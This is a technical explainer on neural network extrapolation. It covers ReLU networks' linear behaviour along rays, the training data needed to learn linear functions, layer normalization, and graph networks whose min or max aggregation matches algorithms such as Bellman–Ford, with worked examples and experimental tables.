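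Later theory supports the extension to deeper networks. Ziomek and colleagues consider activation functions for which multiplying the input by any λ > 0 multiplies the output by λⁿ. They show that the kernel of a fully connected network with L layers then grows approximately as the size of the input raised to the power n^L. For ReLU, n is 1, so growth is linear at any depth. For the square of ReLU, n is 2, so three layers would give an eighth power.

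### Which functions this rules out

A network that ends up straight along every ray cannot match x², √x or a cosine far from the data. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate sums of cosines, sums of square roots and quadratic functions. The training inputs had one, two or eight coordinates, each between −0.5 and 0.5 or between −1 and 1, or lay on a sphere of radius 0.5 or 1. The test inputs reached out to 2, 5 or 10. In the cosine task, the target was cos(2πx) in each dimension, and the networks did not continue the wave even when the training range was −1 to 1, which contains two complete periods.

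These tests measured error as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the true value. For the tangent to x² at x = 1, the error is 64% at x = 5. Further out, it approaches 100% but never exceeds it, because the line becomes negligible compared with the parabola. A MAPE close to 100% on a quadratic target can therefore mean the prediction is too small by a factor of a thousand.

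Theorem 1 only concerns what happens along each ray, and β_v can be different for every direction. Many nonlinear functions pass this test:

- The absolute value |x| has slope 1 along both rays from the origin.
- The maximum of a fixed number of inputs is straight along rays, since max(3t, 2t) = 3t for every positive t.
- The distance from the origin, √(x₁² + x₂²), is curved if one walks past the origin at some distance, but straight if one walks directly away from it.

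The product x₁x₂ fails, because it grows like t² along the diagonal.

The theorem does not guarantee that a network will learn any of these functions correctly, because it does not specify the value of β_v. The three training points used above also lie on the graph of |x|, for which the correct slope is 1. The infinitely wide network's slope approaches 0.795, so at x = 5 it predicts 4.13 instead of 5.

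Of the four functions, the MLPs of Xu and colleagues could in practice extrapolate only the L1 norm, |x₁| + … + |x_d|, and only with suitable settings. In one plot a network continues |x| correctly on both sides of the data, while in another a network with different settings learns |x| within the data but misses it outside.

### What data a linear function needs

Linear functions were the only targets that the MLPs extrapolated well across many settings. These functions include useful operations, such as adding the weight of an edge to a distance, as Bellman–Ford does. Even for linear functions, MLPs need the right training data to extrapolate well.

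If a network with one input and no biases is trained on examples of y = 2x with x > 0, it learns nothing about negative inputs. Units with positive w are active only for positive inputs, and units with negative w only for negative inputs, so the examples never change the units that produce the output for x < 0. At x = −3 the network still predicts its initial value, which is 0 on average, although the correct answer is −6. A single example at x = −1 would correct this. Linear regression through the origin would not need that example, because one example at any x other than 0 determines the whole line.

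Lemma 1 extends the fix to d input dimensions. If the training set contains d vectors at right angles to one another, along with their negatives, a two-layer ReLU MLP trained in the NTK regime learns a linear target exactly for every input, however large. That takes 2d examples, twice as many as linear regression needs.

One can read the reason directly off the kernel. For any two inputs,

$$K(x,x') - K(x,-x') = x\cdot x'$$

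because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. If two opposite examples have opposite labels, they can enter the solution with opposite coefficients, and their curved parts cancel. What remains is a linear function that fits all the data, and since it has the form of the kernel solution, it is the kernel solution.

For example, if the target is x₁ + x₂ and the training set contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, the infinitely wide network predicts 1.57 at (1, 1), where the answer is 2, and −0.16 at (−1, −1), where the answer is −2. Adding (−1, 0) and (0, −1) to the training set, both with label −1, makes both predictions exactly right.

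Xu and colleagues prove the lemma by a longer route, but one step does not hold for more than one input. For a vector w of length 1, they treat (w·β)w as equal to β, which is false unless β points along w. The lemma is still true, as the identity above shows. They also confirm it numerically, with kernel regression reaching zero test error, up to machine precision, when trained on 100 randomly rotated sets of 2d examples.

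Training data rarely comes in exactly opposite pairs, so Theorem 2 gives a more practical condition. The support of the training distribution must contain a connected set that reaches every direction from the origin. A cube or sphere centred on the origin qualifies, but a cube in which every input lies between 1 and 3 does not. If the condition holds, the prediction at any given input converges to the correct value as the number of examples grows. The error can still be large far from the origin, because the proof uses a network without biases, whose output is exactly linear along each ray from the origin, so any remaining error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance.

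The proof divides the examples into groups of 2d. Each group has some chance of lying close to a set of the kind Lemma 1 requires, so with enough groups one of them almost certainly will. In high dimensions this takes a huge amount of data. With 32 inputs, the chance that a random direction falls within 30 degrees of a given one is about 4 in 100 billion, and among 10,000 random examples, usually no pair comes within 30 degrees of being opposite. Yet the experiments used 10,000 examples, with up to 32 inputs, and the networks extrapolated well when the data covered all directions. It is probably enough for the examples to balance one another on average, but the proof does not show this.

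For those experiments, Xu and colleagues trained on inputs between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10 (or on spheres of the same radius) and tested on inputs as large as 20 or 50. They then removed directions from the training data in two ways:

- They fixed one input at 0.1. This raised the error, but the result reveals little about ReLU networks in particular, because no method can learn the effect of an input that never varies.
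- They allowed some inputs to take only positive values, or only negative ones. With 32 inputs, they restricted 1, 16 or all 32 of them. The networks often failed here too, although linear regression would have recovered the function exactly from the same examples.

The restriction to positive values is therefore the better evidence that ReLU networks need more varied data than linear models do.

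Xu and colleagues suggest that the same requirement helps explain why spurious correlations harm extrapolation. If a collection of images shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the condition of Theorem 2 fails. They also prove a result with a similar condition on the training graphs of a GNN.

In many algorithmic tasks the condition fails because distances and edge weights are usually positive, so a network that learns to add them sees no examples with negative inputs. The missing directions may not matter, since the test inputs are positive too, but Theorem 2 gives no guarantee in this case. Predictions can be wrong even between the directions in the data, as in the example with two training points, where (1, 1) lies midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

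### Other activation functions

ReLU causes the straight lines, and networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues trained MLPs with tanh, cosine and quadratic activations on tanh, cosine, quadratic and linear targets. The networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target. Tanh networks, for example, succeeded on the tanh target but failed on the others.

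Each success depended on certain conditions. In the tanh task, the training inputs ran from −100 to 100 and the test inputs extended to ±200. Tanh is practically constant beyond about ±5, so the network only had to continue a flat line outside the training range. Xu and colleagues note that this works only if the training range is wide enough.

For quadratic targets, the training inputs lay between −1 and 1 and the test inputs between −5 and 5. A two-layer network with quadratic activation extrapolated successfully, but a four-layer network failed because it squares its values three times and so computes a polynomial of degree up to eight. Inside the training range, the terms above degree two can cancel well enough to give a good fit, but further out, small errors in their coefficients dominate the output.

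Cosine activations are the natural choice for periodic targets, but they were hard to train on high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues limited this test to one or two inputs and reported only networks whose MAPE on the training data was below 100%. The successes therefore show that a network with a periodic activation can continue a wave once it has learned it, but not how often training succeeds.

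In all these cases, someone had to know the right kind of nonlinearity beforehand. A network with a quadratic activation extrapolates a parabola because the designer has already supplied the squaring, so the network only has to learn the coefficients.

### Normalization layers

Many modern networks use *layer normalization*, which breaks the straight-line pattern. It takes the values of all the units in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do the values 200, 400 and 600. If all the inputs to a network grow by a large factor, the normalized values hardly change, and the output levels off.

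Ziomek and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide, fully connected networks. Without layer normalization, there is always some finite training set after which the average prediction grows without limit. With at least one normalization anywhere in the network, the average prediction stays bounded for every training set, however far the input is from the data. The bound printed in the paper contains the square root of the largest label, which cannot be right, since doubling all the labels doubles the prediction. The steps of the proof, with this corrected, give

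$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]| \;\le\; \frac{C\, n\, \max_i |y_i|}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

for n training examples. C is a limit on the kernel K(x, x), and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between the training examples. Two nearly identical examples make λ_min almost zero, so the bound can be too large to be of practical use. It also depends on how the network learns. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalization have weights that fit the training data equally well but produce outputs of any size, and the theorem works only because gradient descent from a random start avoids such weights.

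Ziomek and colleagues compared finite networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. The plain ReLU network continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of the networks with layer normalization soon became flat. Layer normalization therefore prevented the one kind of extrapolation that plain ReLU networks do well, which is continuing a straight line. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded prediction need not be correct and that for some data the prediction should continue the trend.

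Predictions that flatten out beyond the training range can still be more accurate than ones that continue in a straight line. In one test, networks trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms had to predict a structural property of larger ones. All the methods did about equally well within the training range, with R² between 0.58 and 0.61. On the larger proteins, the networks with layer normalization reached 0.50, the plain network 0.31, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, 0.27. XGBoost's predictions normally become constant outside the training range too, so bounded predictions alone cannot explain why the normalized networks did better.

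### Images and text

Networks that take images or text as inputs can behave in a way that at first seems to contradict Theorem 1. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks on eight datasets and found that predictions drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the *optimal constant solution*, their term for the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, the optimal constant solution is the share of each class in the training data.

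To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the tested network's predictions were to the constant. This held for image networks and a language model, and for three different loss functions. With one of these loss functions, the network also predicts how uncertain its answer is. This predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network.

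The proposed explanation is that each layer's weight matrix responds strongly only to the few directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input produces internal values that lie mostly outside those directions, so the values shrink from layer to layer until the biases determine the output. In the trained networks, the output from the biases alone was close to the optimal constant solution.

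Kang and colleagues support part of this with a theorem about deep ReLU networks without biases that sort inputs into two classes. If the network is deep and wide enough, gradient descent in infinitesimal steps pushes each weight matrix towards rank one. A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in its input. If the internal values at any layer have little component along that layer's direction, the network's final output is small.

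This result and Theorem 1 are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. The networks in Kang and colleagues' theorem have no biases, so multiplying an input by 10 multiplies the output by exactly 10, and the output follows a straight line along any ray from the origin. Their theorem covers inputs of length at most 1 and concerns changes in direction. Most of their experiments also changed the content of the inputs, for example by rotating digits, adding noise to photographs or replacing photographs with sketches. The same network can give nearly constant outputs for unfamiliar images of ordinary brightness and still produce ever larger outputs as the pixel values of a familiar image are scaled up. Normalization may also affect the experimental results, since standard versions of some of the architectures contain normalization layers.

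Ziomek and colleagues give a related explanation based on the kernel. When the number of inputs is very high, the kernel of a ReLU network is approximately constant as long as the inputs are not too large. The predictions can then be nearly constant across most of the space outside the training data and grow linearly only further out.

A constant output is rarely correct, but it is predictable, so a designer can make it harmless. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action in an image task with ten classes, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. Without seeing the image, the expected reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining has the highest expected reward under the optimal constant solution. As they added noise to the images, the network abstained more and more often. An ordinary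 classifier instead reverts to the class frequencies in its training data and keeps guessing. Reverting to a constant is little help when a network has to learn an algorithm such as sorting or addition, because it must give the correct output for a long input, and the average output from training is almost never correct.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the idea of missing directions to networks whose kernel changes during training. It describes the prediction as a sum of kernel contributions accumulated over the whole of training. Extrapolation should then fail when a test input depends on gradient directions that the training data did not cover. After a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its gradients for these digits formed separate clusters, while those for the digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. In a test with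 ten printed images of each digit, accuracy was higher where the gradients were more similar to those of the training data. This is only a correlation in a small experiment, and unlike Theorem 2, it gives no condition that can be checked before training.

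## 2020–2021: graph networks whose structure matches the algorithm

ReLU MLPs extrapolate reliably only when the target is linear, and the length of a shortest path is not a linear function of the edge weights. Yet researchers had already trained graph networks made of MLPs to find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in the training data. Xu and colleagues proposed an explanation in the same paper as their theorems on ReLU networks, released in September 2020 and last revised in March 2021. They argue that the architecture already contained the algorithm's nonlinear step, so the MLPs only had to learn a linear one.

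### A minimum in place of the sum

The successful networks took a minimum over the messages from a node's neighbours instead of adding them up. Round k computes

$$h_u^{(k)} = \min_{v \in N(u)} \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\, h_v^{(k-1)},\, w_{(v,u)}\big)$$

and the Bellman–Ford update is

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v \in N(u)} \big(d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\big)$$

If each node's vector holds its current distance estimate, the two formulas agree as soon as the MLP computes

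$$0 \cdot h_u + 1 \cdot h_v + 1 \cdot w$$

The module therefore has to learn only three coefficients. The network then handles a weight of 500 as well as a weight of 5, because addition and the minimum work the same way at every scale.

Slightly wrong coefficients do little harm over a few rounds. If the network multiplies every edge weight by 1.01 instead of 1, all distances come out 1% too long. But an error in the coefficient of h_v compounds with each round. If that coefficient is 1.01, a route of three edges of weight 1 comes out 1% too long, and a route of 100 such edges 70%.

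Theorem 2, on learning linear functions, makes it plausible that training finds the right coefficients, but does not prove it. The theorem concerns an MLP that receives the correct output for each input during training, whereas the modules of a GNN usually learn only from the final answer. It also sets a condition on the training data that positive distances and weights do not meet.

A network also cannot store the infinite distances that Bellman–Ford starts with, so it needs some finite number L instead. If L is 1,000, a node the algorithm has not reached counts as 1,000 away. This is harmless as long as all real distances are below 1,000, but with much larger weights, a false route that starts at an unreached node can come out shorter than the real one. Linear modules therefore reproduce Bellman–Ford only up to a limit that depends on L.

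### Why a sum needs nonlinear modules

Linear modules are no longer enough when the network takes a sum instead of a minimum. If all modules are linear and the network only adds up their outputs, its final answer for any fixed graph is a linear function of the edge weights. The value of a linear function at the average of two inputs is the average of its values at those inputs, and shortest distances lack this property.

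Take a triangle with a direct edge from s to t and a detour through a third node.

| Direct edge | Two edges of the detour | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 2 |
| 3 (average) | 2 and 2 (average) | 3 |

If a network uses only linear modules and sums and gets the first two rows right, it must output 2 for the third row, where the correct answer is 3. At least one module therefore has to be nonlinear.

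ReLU units can compute the minimum of two numbers exactly, because min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y). A module could use this to compare a node's current estimate with the length of the route through one neighbour and output the improvement. But the network then adds the improvements from all neighbours. If the current estimate is 10 and the routes through two neighbours have lengths 8 and 7, the improvements are 2 and 3, and the new estimate is 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 7.

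The modules could instead approximate the minimum with exponentials and a logarithm, which works within the training range but fails beyond it. Suppose a module has learned e^(−x) for distances from 0 to 5 and continues along the tangent at 5. For a distance of 8 it outputs −0.013, although e^(−x) is never negative. If the other messages are also negative, so is their sum. The module that learned the logarithm never received a negative input in training, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

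Xu and colleagues do not expect sum-based networks to extrapolate on shortest paths. Theorem 1 gives good reason to expect failure but does not prove it, because some nonlinear functions, including the minimum of two numbers, are linear along every ray from the origin.

Sums were nevertheless the standard choice, because *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) had shown that they can distinguish some graphs that averages and maxima cannot. For example, if one node has a red and a green neighbour and another has two of each, both nodes get the same average and the same maximum, but different sums. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023), in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, point out that the theoretical guarantee for sums covers only graphs of a specific size for any given network, and that it concerns telling graphs apart rather than approximating functions on them. A network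 that learns an algorithm for graphs of any size has to approximate a function, and has to do so at every size.

### Linear algorithmic alignment

Xu and colleagues turn the Bellman–Ford example into a general statement, Hypothesis 1, which they call *linear algorithmic alignment*. Let f be a target function that assigns a real number to every input in a set X, and let N be a network with m MLP modules. The hypothesis assumes that there are linear functions g₁, …, g_m such that N computes f once each gᵢ takes the place of the i-th module. It then claims that for every ε > 0 there is a training set

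$$\{(x_i, f(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{n} \subset D \subsetneq X$$

from which N, trained by gradient descent with squared loss, learns a function f̂ with

$$\|\hat f - f\| < \epsilon$$

(The notation is slightly loose, since D contains inputs and the training set contains inputs with their labels.)

This condition is stricter than the 2019 definition, under which a sum-based network could align with Bellman–Ford by means of exponentials and logarithms.

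In an earlier wording, which Xu and colleagues reproduce in their slides, f was an algorithm and the accompanying claim covered only GNNs and dynamic programming. The published version applies to any function and any network with MLP modules.

Its conclusion is only that some suitable training set exists, not which examples the set contains, how many there are, or whether ordinary random data would do. If X is bounded, a training set that covers almost all of X could satisfy the hypothesis without any real extrapolation, because D only has to leave out some part of X.

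The hypothesis does not define ‖f̂ − f‖, which matters if X is unbounded. A network that has learned a slope of 1.001 instead of 1 is off by 1 at x = 1,000 and by 1,000 at x = 1,000,000. Its absolute error is unbounded, although its relative error is always 0.1%. A practical version of the claim would have to use relative error or limit the range of inputs.

The hypothesis also does not rule out extrapolation by a network whose modules must learn nonlinear functions. This can happen, since plain MLPs sometimes extrapolated the L1 norm, which is nonlinear.

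### A proof for the maximum degree

Xu and colleagues prove the hypothesis for only one task, finding the maximum degree of a graph, which is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. The algorithm counts each node's neighbours and takes the largest count, so it needs a sum over neighbours followed by a maximum over nodes.

By Corollary 1, GNNs with sums in both places do not extrapolate well on this task. To see why in the simplest case, suppose all nodes have the same feature and the network has one round. Every message is then identical, so the sum of all the messages is a multiple of the number of edges. A star with three leaves and a path on four nodes both have three edges, so the network must give them the same answer, although their maximum degrees are 3 and 2.

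Even if all graphs were complete (every pair of nodes connected), the final MLP would have to learn a curve. A complete graph of 20 nodes has 190 edges and maximum degree 19, and one of 30 nodes has 435 edges and maximum degree 29. The straight line through these two points gives a maximum degree of 213 for a complete graph of 100 nodes, which has 4,950 edges and an actual maximum degree of 99.

With a maximum as the readout, the modules only have to be linear. Each message is 1, the sum at each node is its degree, and the readout selects the largest degree. Alignment also requires keeping the sum over neighbours, because the maximum of several identical messages is the same for any number of neighbours, as *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* also notes.

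Theorem 3 gives a condition under which training finds this solution. It concerns a one-layer GNN with a max readout, trained with squared loss in the NTK regime, on graphs whose nodes all have the same feature. For each training graph, form the vector

$$(d_{\max},\; d_{\min},\; d_{\max} N_{\max},\; d_{\min} N_{\min})$$

where d_max and d_min are the highest and lowest degrees in the graph, and N_max and N_min are the numbers of nodes that have them. If the vectors of the training graphs span four-dimensional space, the network learns the maximum degree.

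The lowest degree matters because the readout takes the maximum of each entry of the node vectors separately, and some entries can be negative. If each neighbour contributes −2 to an entry, that entry is −6 for a node with three neighbours and −2 for a node with one. The maximum is −2, from the node with the lowest degree.

Four small graphs are enough to meet the condition.

| Graph | d_max | d_min | d_max·N_max | d_min·N_min |
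|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path on 3 nodes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Path on 4 nodes | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Star with 3 leaves | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

In effect, the network's answer is a weighted sum of the four entries, with weights p, q, r and s, and each training graph supplies one equation:

$$\begin{aligned}
2p + q + 2r + 2s &= 2\\
2p + q + 4r + 2s &= 2\\
3p + q + 3r + 3s &= 3\\
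2p + 2q + 6r + 6s &= 2
\end{aligned}$$

The first two equations differ only in the third term, so r = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives p + s = 1, and putting this back into the first gives q = 0. The triangle's equation becomes 2p + 6s = 2, which together with p + s = 1 gives s = 0 and p = 1. The network therefore outputs exactly the highest degree.

Cycles do not meet the condition, because a cycle of n nodes always gives (2, 2, 2n, 2n). A weight of 1 on either the highest or the lowest degree therefore fits all cycles. A network that put the weight on the lowest degree would output 1 for the star, where the maximum degree is 3.

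Training graphs can meet the condition even when they all have the same minimum degree, although Xu and colleagues write that it fails whenever they all have the same maximum or minimum degree. Trees are an example, since every tree with at least two nodes has a minimum degree of 1. Replacing the triangle in the table with a six-node tree in which two connected nodes have two leaves each gives the vector (3, 1, 6, 4), and the four vectors still span the space.

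### Tests on maximum degree and shortest paths

Earlier studies of GNN extrapolation had mainly tested larger graphs. Xu and colleagues also varied the graph structure, edge weights and node features.

For the maximum degree, the training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs had 50 to 100. For shortest paths, the training graphs had 20 to 40 nodes and edge weights from 1 to 5, and the test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and weights up to 10. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

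| Task | Network | Inside the training range | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | sum readout | 6.5% | 70.6% |
| Maximum degree | max readout | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path | sum | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Shortest path | min | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The sum-based networks did moderately well on familiar graphs and failed on unfamiliar ones, while the matched networks made almost no errors on either. In the shortest-path test, the better network used a minimum for both aggregation and readout. Xu and colleagues describe the worse one as having a sum readout, so the readout may account for part of the difference.

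A minimum readout over all nodes can compute shortest paths even though the source always has a distance of 0. In the last round, linear modules can add a large number to the value of every node except the target, so the smallest value is the target's distance.

The networks had three rounds, and the source and target were always only a few edges apart. The larger test graphs had more nodes and more alternative routes but did not require more steps of the algorithm. The near-zero error is strong evidence that the networks extrapolate to weights twice as large and to graphs with more nodes, but not that they extrapolate to inputs that need more steps than those in training.

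### The training graphs matter too

Xu and colleagues then trained the matched networks on one type of graph at a time. The table lists the types from sparse to dense, with extrapolation errors (MAPE). A ladder is two parallel paths joined by rungs, every node of a 4-regular graph has four neighbours, and an expander has no part that is only weakly connected to the rest.

| Training graphs | Maximum degree | Shortest path |
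|---|---|---|
| Paths | 94.5% | 33.6% |
| Trees | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Cycles | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Ladders | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| 4-regular graphs | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| General graphs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Expanders | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Complete graphs | 0.1% | 8.9% |

For the maximum degree, the errors mostly agree with Theorem 3. Paths, cycles, ladders and 4-regular graphs all violate its condition, and networks trained on them did worse than the others. Complete graphs are an exception. Xu and colleagues say the theorem predicts success for them, but a complete graph of n nodes gives (n − 1, n − 1, n(n − 1), n(n − 1)). These vectors span only two dimensions, as those of cycles do, so complete graphs also violate the condition. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

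The theorem also doesn't explain the size of the errors. The maximum degree is 2 in every cycle and in every path with at least three nodes, so networks trained on either type were given only one correct answer. Yet the error was 6.4% for networks trained on cycles and 94.5% for those trained on paths.

For shortest paths, the errors fall as the training graphs become denser, reach zero for general graphs and rise again for the densest. The architecture was suitable in every case, so the difference must come from the training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks trained on very sparse or very dense graphs learn degenerate solutions, which are rules that give the right answers in training but are not the shortest-path algorithm.

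Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Paths and trees have only one route between two nodes without backtracking, so the network never has to compare a direct route with a detour. Cycles have two routes, but on a cycle of 20 nodes, a target three edges away in one direction is 17 edges away in the other. Even if the three edges each have weight 5 and the 17 each have weight 1, the direct route is shorter, with a total of 15 against 17. Complete graphs have many routes, but the shortest distances vary little. If the weights are spread evenly between 1 and 5, more than 90% of the distances in a complete graph of 30 nodes lie between 1 and 3.5.

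The best training graphs also depend on the task, since trees were ideal for learning the maximum degree but among the worst for shortest paths. A network that fully satisfies the assumption of Hypothesis 1 can therefore still fail when trained on ordinary-looking data. This is consistent with the hypothesis, whose conclusion is only that some suitable training set exists.

### Putting the nonlinearity into the input

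A designer can put a nonlinear step in either the architecture or the input. To put it in the input, the designer writes the target as f = g ∘ h, where h transforms the input and g is a function that the network can extrapolate. For example, if the network has to learn x², the designer could supply x² as an additional input, so that the network only has to learn a coefficient of 1.

Xu and colleagues tested this on the n-body problem, in which a network predicts the motion of objects under gravity. The velocity V of body i after a short time dt is approximately

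$$V_i(t+1) \approx V_i(t) + C\,dt \sum_{j \ne i} m_j\, \frac{x_j - x_i}{\|x_j - x_i\|^3}$$

where m is mass, x is position and C is a constant. The sum over the other bodies matches a GNN with sum aggregation, so here a sum is the right operation. But each term of the sum multiplies a mass by a nonlinear function of the positions, and the message module has to learn this product.

ReLU networks are poorly suited to such a function. The force of gravity is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance. Suppose a network received r directly and learned 1/r² for distances of 1 and more. If it continued along the tangent at 1, it would output 2.8 at a distance of 0.1, where the correct value is 100.

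In the alternative version, Xu and colleagues gave the network the complete term for each pair of bodies as an edge feature. The modules then only had to pass these terms on, multiply their sum by a constant and add the current velocity. The tests used masses twice as large as in training, or bodies closer together than in training.

| Input features | Inside the training range | Larger masses | Shorter distances |
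|---|---|---|---|
| Masses, positions and velocities | 1.2% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| With the transformed edge features | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The original network's errors are much smaller than the 70.6% for the maximum degree, but they are errors in the next velocity, most of which is just the current velocity. If a body's speed is 10 and gravity raises it to 11, a network that ignores gravity is off by only 9%. The error in the predicted force could therefore be much larger than the error in the velocity.

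The theory also offers an explanation for why the 2016 interaction network handled twelve bodies after training on six. Its first MLP computes the effect of one body on another, a nonlinear function whose form does not depend on the number of bodies. With twelve bodies, this MLP could therefore still receive masses and distances mostly within the training range. The second MLP receives larger sums than in training, but if the effects represent accelerations, it only has to multiply their sum by a constant and add the old velocity, which is a linear function. The later experiment supports this explanation, because the network with the original features did worse when the masses or distances were outside the training range.

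### Multiplication through logarithms

Arithmetic offers an even simpler example. ReLU networks cannot extrapolate the product of two numbers, but for positive numbers

$$a \cdot b = e^{\log a + \log b}$$

If the architecture contains the logarithm and the exponential, the part between them is linear. Coefficients of 1 and 1 give multiplication, 1 and −1 give division, and a single coefficient of ½ gives a square root. Xu and colleagues cite the arithmetic units of Trask and colleagues (2018) and Madsen and Johansen (2020) as examples of this design.

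Small errors in the coefficients distort the result more here than in addition. If both coefficients are 1.01 instead of 1, the network computes (ab)^1.01, which is 2.5% too high for 3 × 4, 6.6% too high for 20 × 30, and about 15% too high for a product of a million. With the same coefficients, a sum would be 1% too high at any size. Even a perfectly aligned architecture therefore needs more precise training to multiply large numbers than to add them. Logarithms are also undefined for zero and negative numbers, so such a unit needs another way to handle them.

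The same transformation can extend the range of a GNN. Suppose each cable in a network works with some probability, independently of the others, and the task is to find the most reliable route. The reliability of a route is the product of its cables' probabilities, so a route of two cables with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a reliability of 0.72. If the designer replaces each probability p with a length of −log p, the products become sums and the most reliable route becomes the shortest one. A GNN with min aggregation again needs only linear modules.

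More elaborate designs give the network a library of symbolic operations, such as ready-made programs for answering questions about images. Xu and colleagues consider these a further step in the same direction.

### How much of the algorithm the designer supplies

One objection is that the designer has already solved the hard part. Finding a shortest path is difficult because one has to choose among many routes, but the architecture does this by taking a minimum, so the network only has to learn to add. In the n-body experiment, the transformed feature is Newton's law of gravity except for a constant. As Xu and colleagues note, the new features add no information, because one can calculate them from the old ones, but the network could not learn this calculation well enough to extrapolate.

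They largely accept the point, and write that extrapolation is harder in general because building in the right nonlinearity often takes domain expertise or a search over models.

The objection is more serious when there are more candidates to try. For aggregation and readout, a designer who considers sums, maxima and minima has only nine combinations to test, and the same few operations serve for many algorithms. Testing them also seems feasible, because in all three experiments the matched design had a lower error even inside the training range, so a designer could have found it without any examples from outside. This may not always work, since a network can fit the training range well with the wrong function. For input features, the list of candidates is endless. Someone who did not know the law of gravity would have to try many combinations of masses, distances and powers before finding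 the right one.

Numeroso chooses operations more systematically, using *tropical algebra*. In one common version of this algebra, the minimum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. The Bellman–Ford update then has the form of an ordinary matrix multiplication. Numeroso uses this connection to derive architectures and proves that they can approximate, to any desired precision, some dynamic programming algorithms that take a minimum. This helps a designer who knows the form of the algorithm, but the proof covers only what the networks can represent, not whether training finds the right weights.

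Xu and colleagues suggest that a network might also learn useful nonlinear features beyond the range of the labelled examples by training on a large amount of unlabelled data. The unlabelled data would still have to cover the wider range. They say this may be why pretrained language models such as BERT cope better with unfamiliar text, but they do not test the idea.

They also raise the possibility of mapping unfamiliar inputs back into the training range. This is simple for shortest paths, because multiplying all weights by 100 multiplies every distance by 100. A designer can divide the weights by the largest one, run the network and multiply the answer by that weight. Even a sum-based network would then cope with a uniform change of scale, though not with a graph with a new structure. This trick, too, relies on knowing something about the task, namely that distances scale with the weights.

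Numeroso gives one reason to train a network to imitate an algorithm the designer already knows. Classical algorithms require inputs in a precise, abstract form, and translating a real problem into that form can lose information. A road network, for instance, has no single correct weight for each road, because travel times depend on traffic, weather and much else. A trained network could learn to derive suitable weights from such data, while its built-in minimum operation chooses the route. The designer needs to know only the algorithm, because the network learns the rule for setting the weights, which nobody can write down.

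## 2019–2026: tests on networks trained to execute algorithms

A theory of which algorithms networks can learn needs tests on many more tasks than shortest paths and maximum degrees. Most of these tests come from *neural algorithmic reasoning*, a research programme that trains neural networks, usually GNNs, to carry out classical algorithms. Its name comes from a 2021 paper by Veličković and Blundell. The long-term aim is to combine the reliability of an algorithm, which works on any valid input, with a neural network's ability to handle raw data. Numeroso, for example, applied such networks to planning and to finding approximate solutions of NP-hard problems. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues note in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) that much of this research is either experimental, without guarantees, or limited to which algorithms a network can represent.

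### Training on every step

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues trained GNNs to imitate Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search, which finds all nodes reachable from a source. Their paper came out almost a year before the theory of linear algorithmic alignment, so the theory explained these results only afterwards.

The network has three parts. An encoder turns the current state of the algorithm, such as the distance estimate at each node, into a vector. A *processor* performs one round of message passing, with the same weights at every step. A decoder turns the result into the new state. After every step, not just the last, training compares the decoded state with the algorithm's own. In the earlier example with nodes s, a, b and t, the rows of the table would be the target distances. The network also predicts each node's *predecessor*, the neighbour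 that comes before it on the best route, and following the predecessors back gives the whole route.

All training graphs had 20 nodes and came from seven families, including trees, grids and loosely connected clusters. The table gives the percentage of correct predecessors after the last step.

| Aggregation | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.8 | 93.9 | 88.8 |
| Average | 93.2 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
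| Sum | 80.5 | 52.1 | 37.3 |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 60.4 | 49.7 | 44.9 |

A maximum suits Bellman–Ford as well as a minimum does, because min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y) and the modules can reverse the signs. The average did almost as well as the maximum on graphs with 20 nodes, but less than half as well on those with 100. With a sum, the predicted distances on 100-node graphs grew so large that their mean squared error was infinite.

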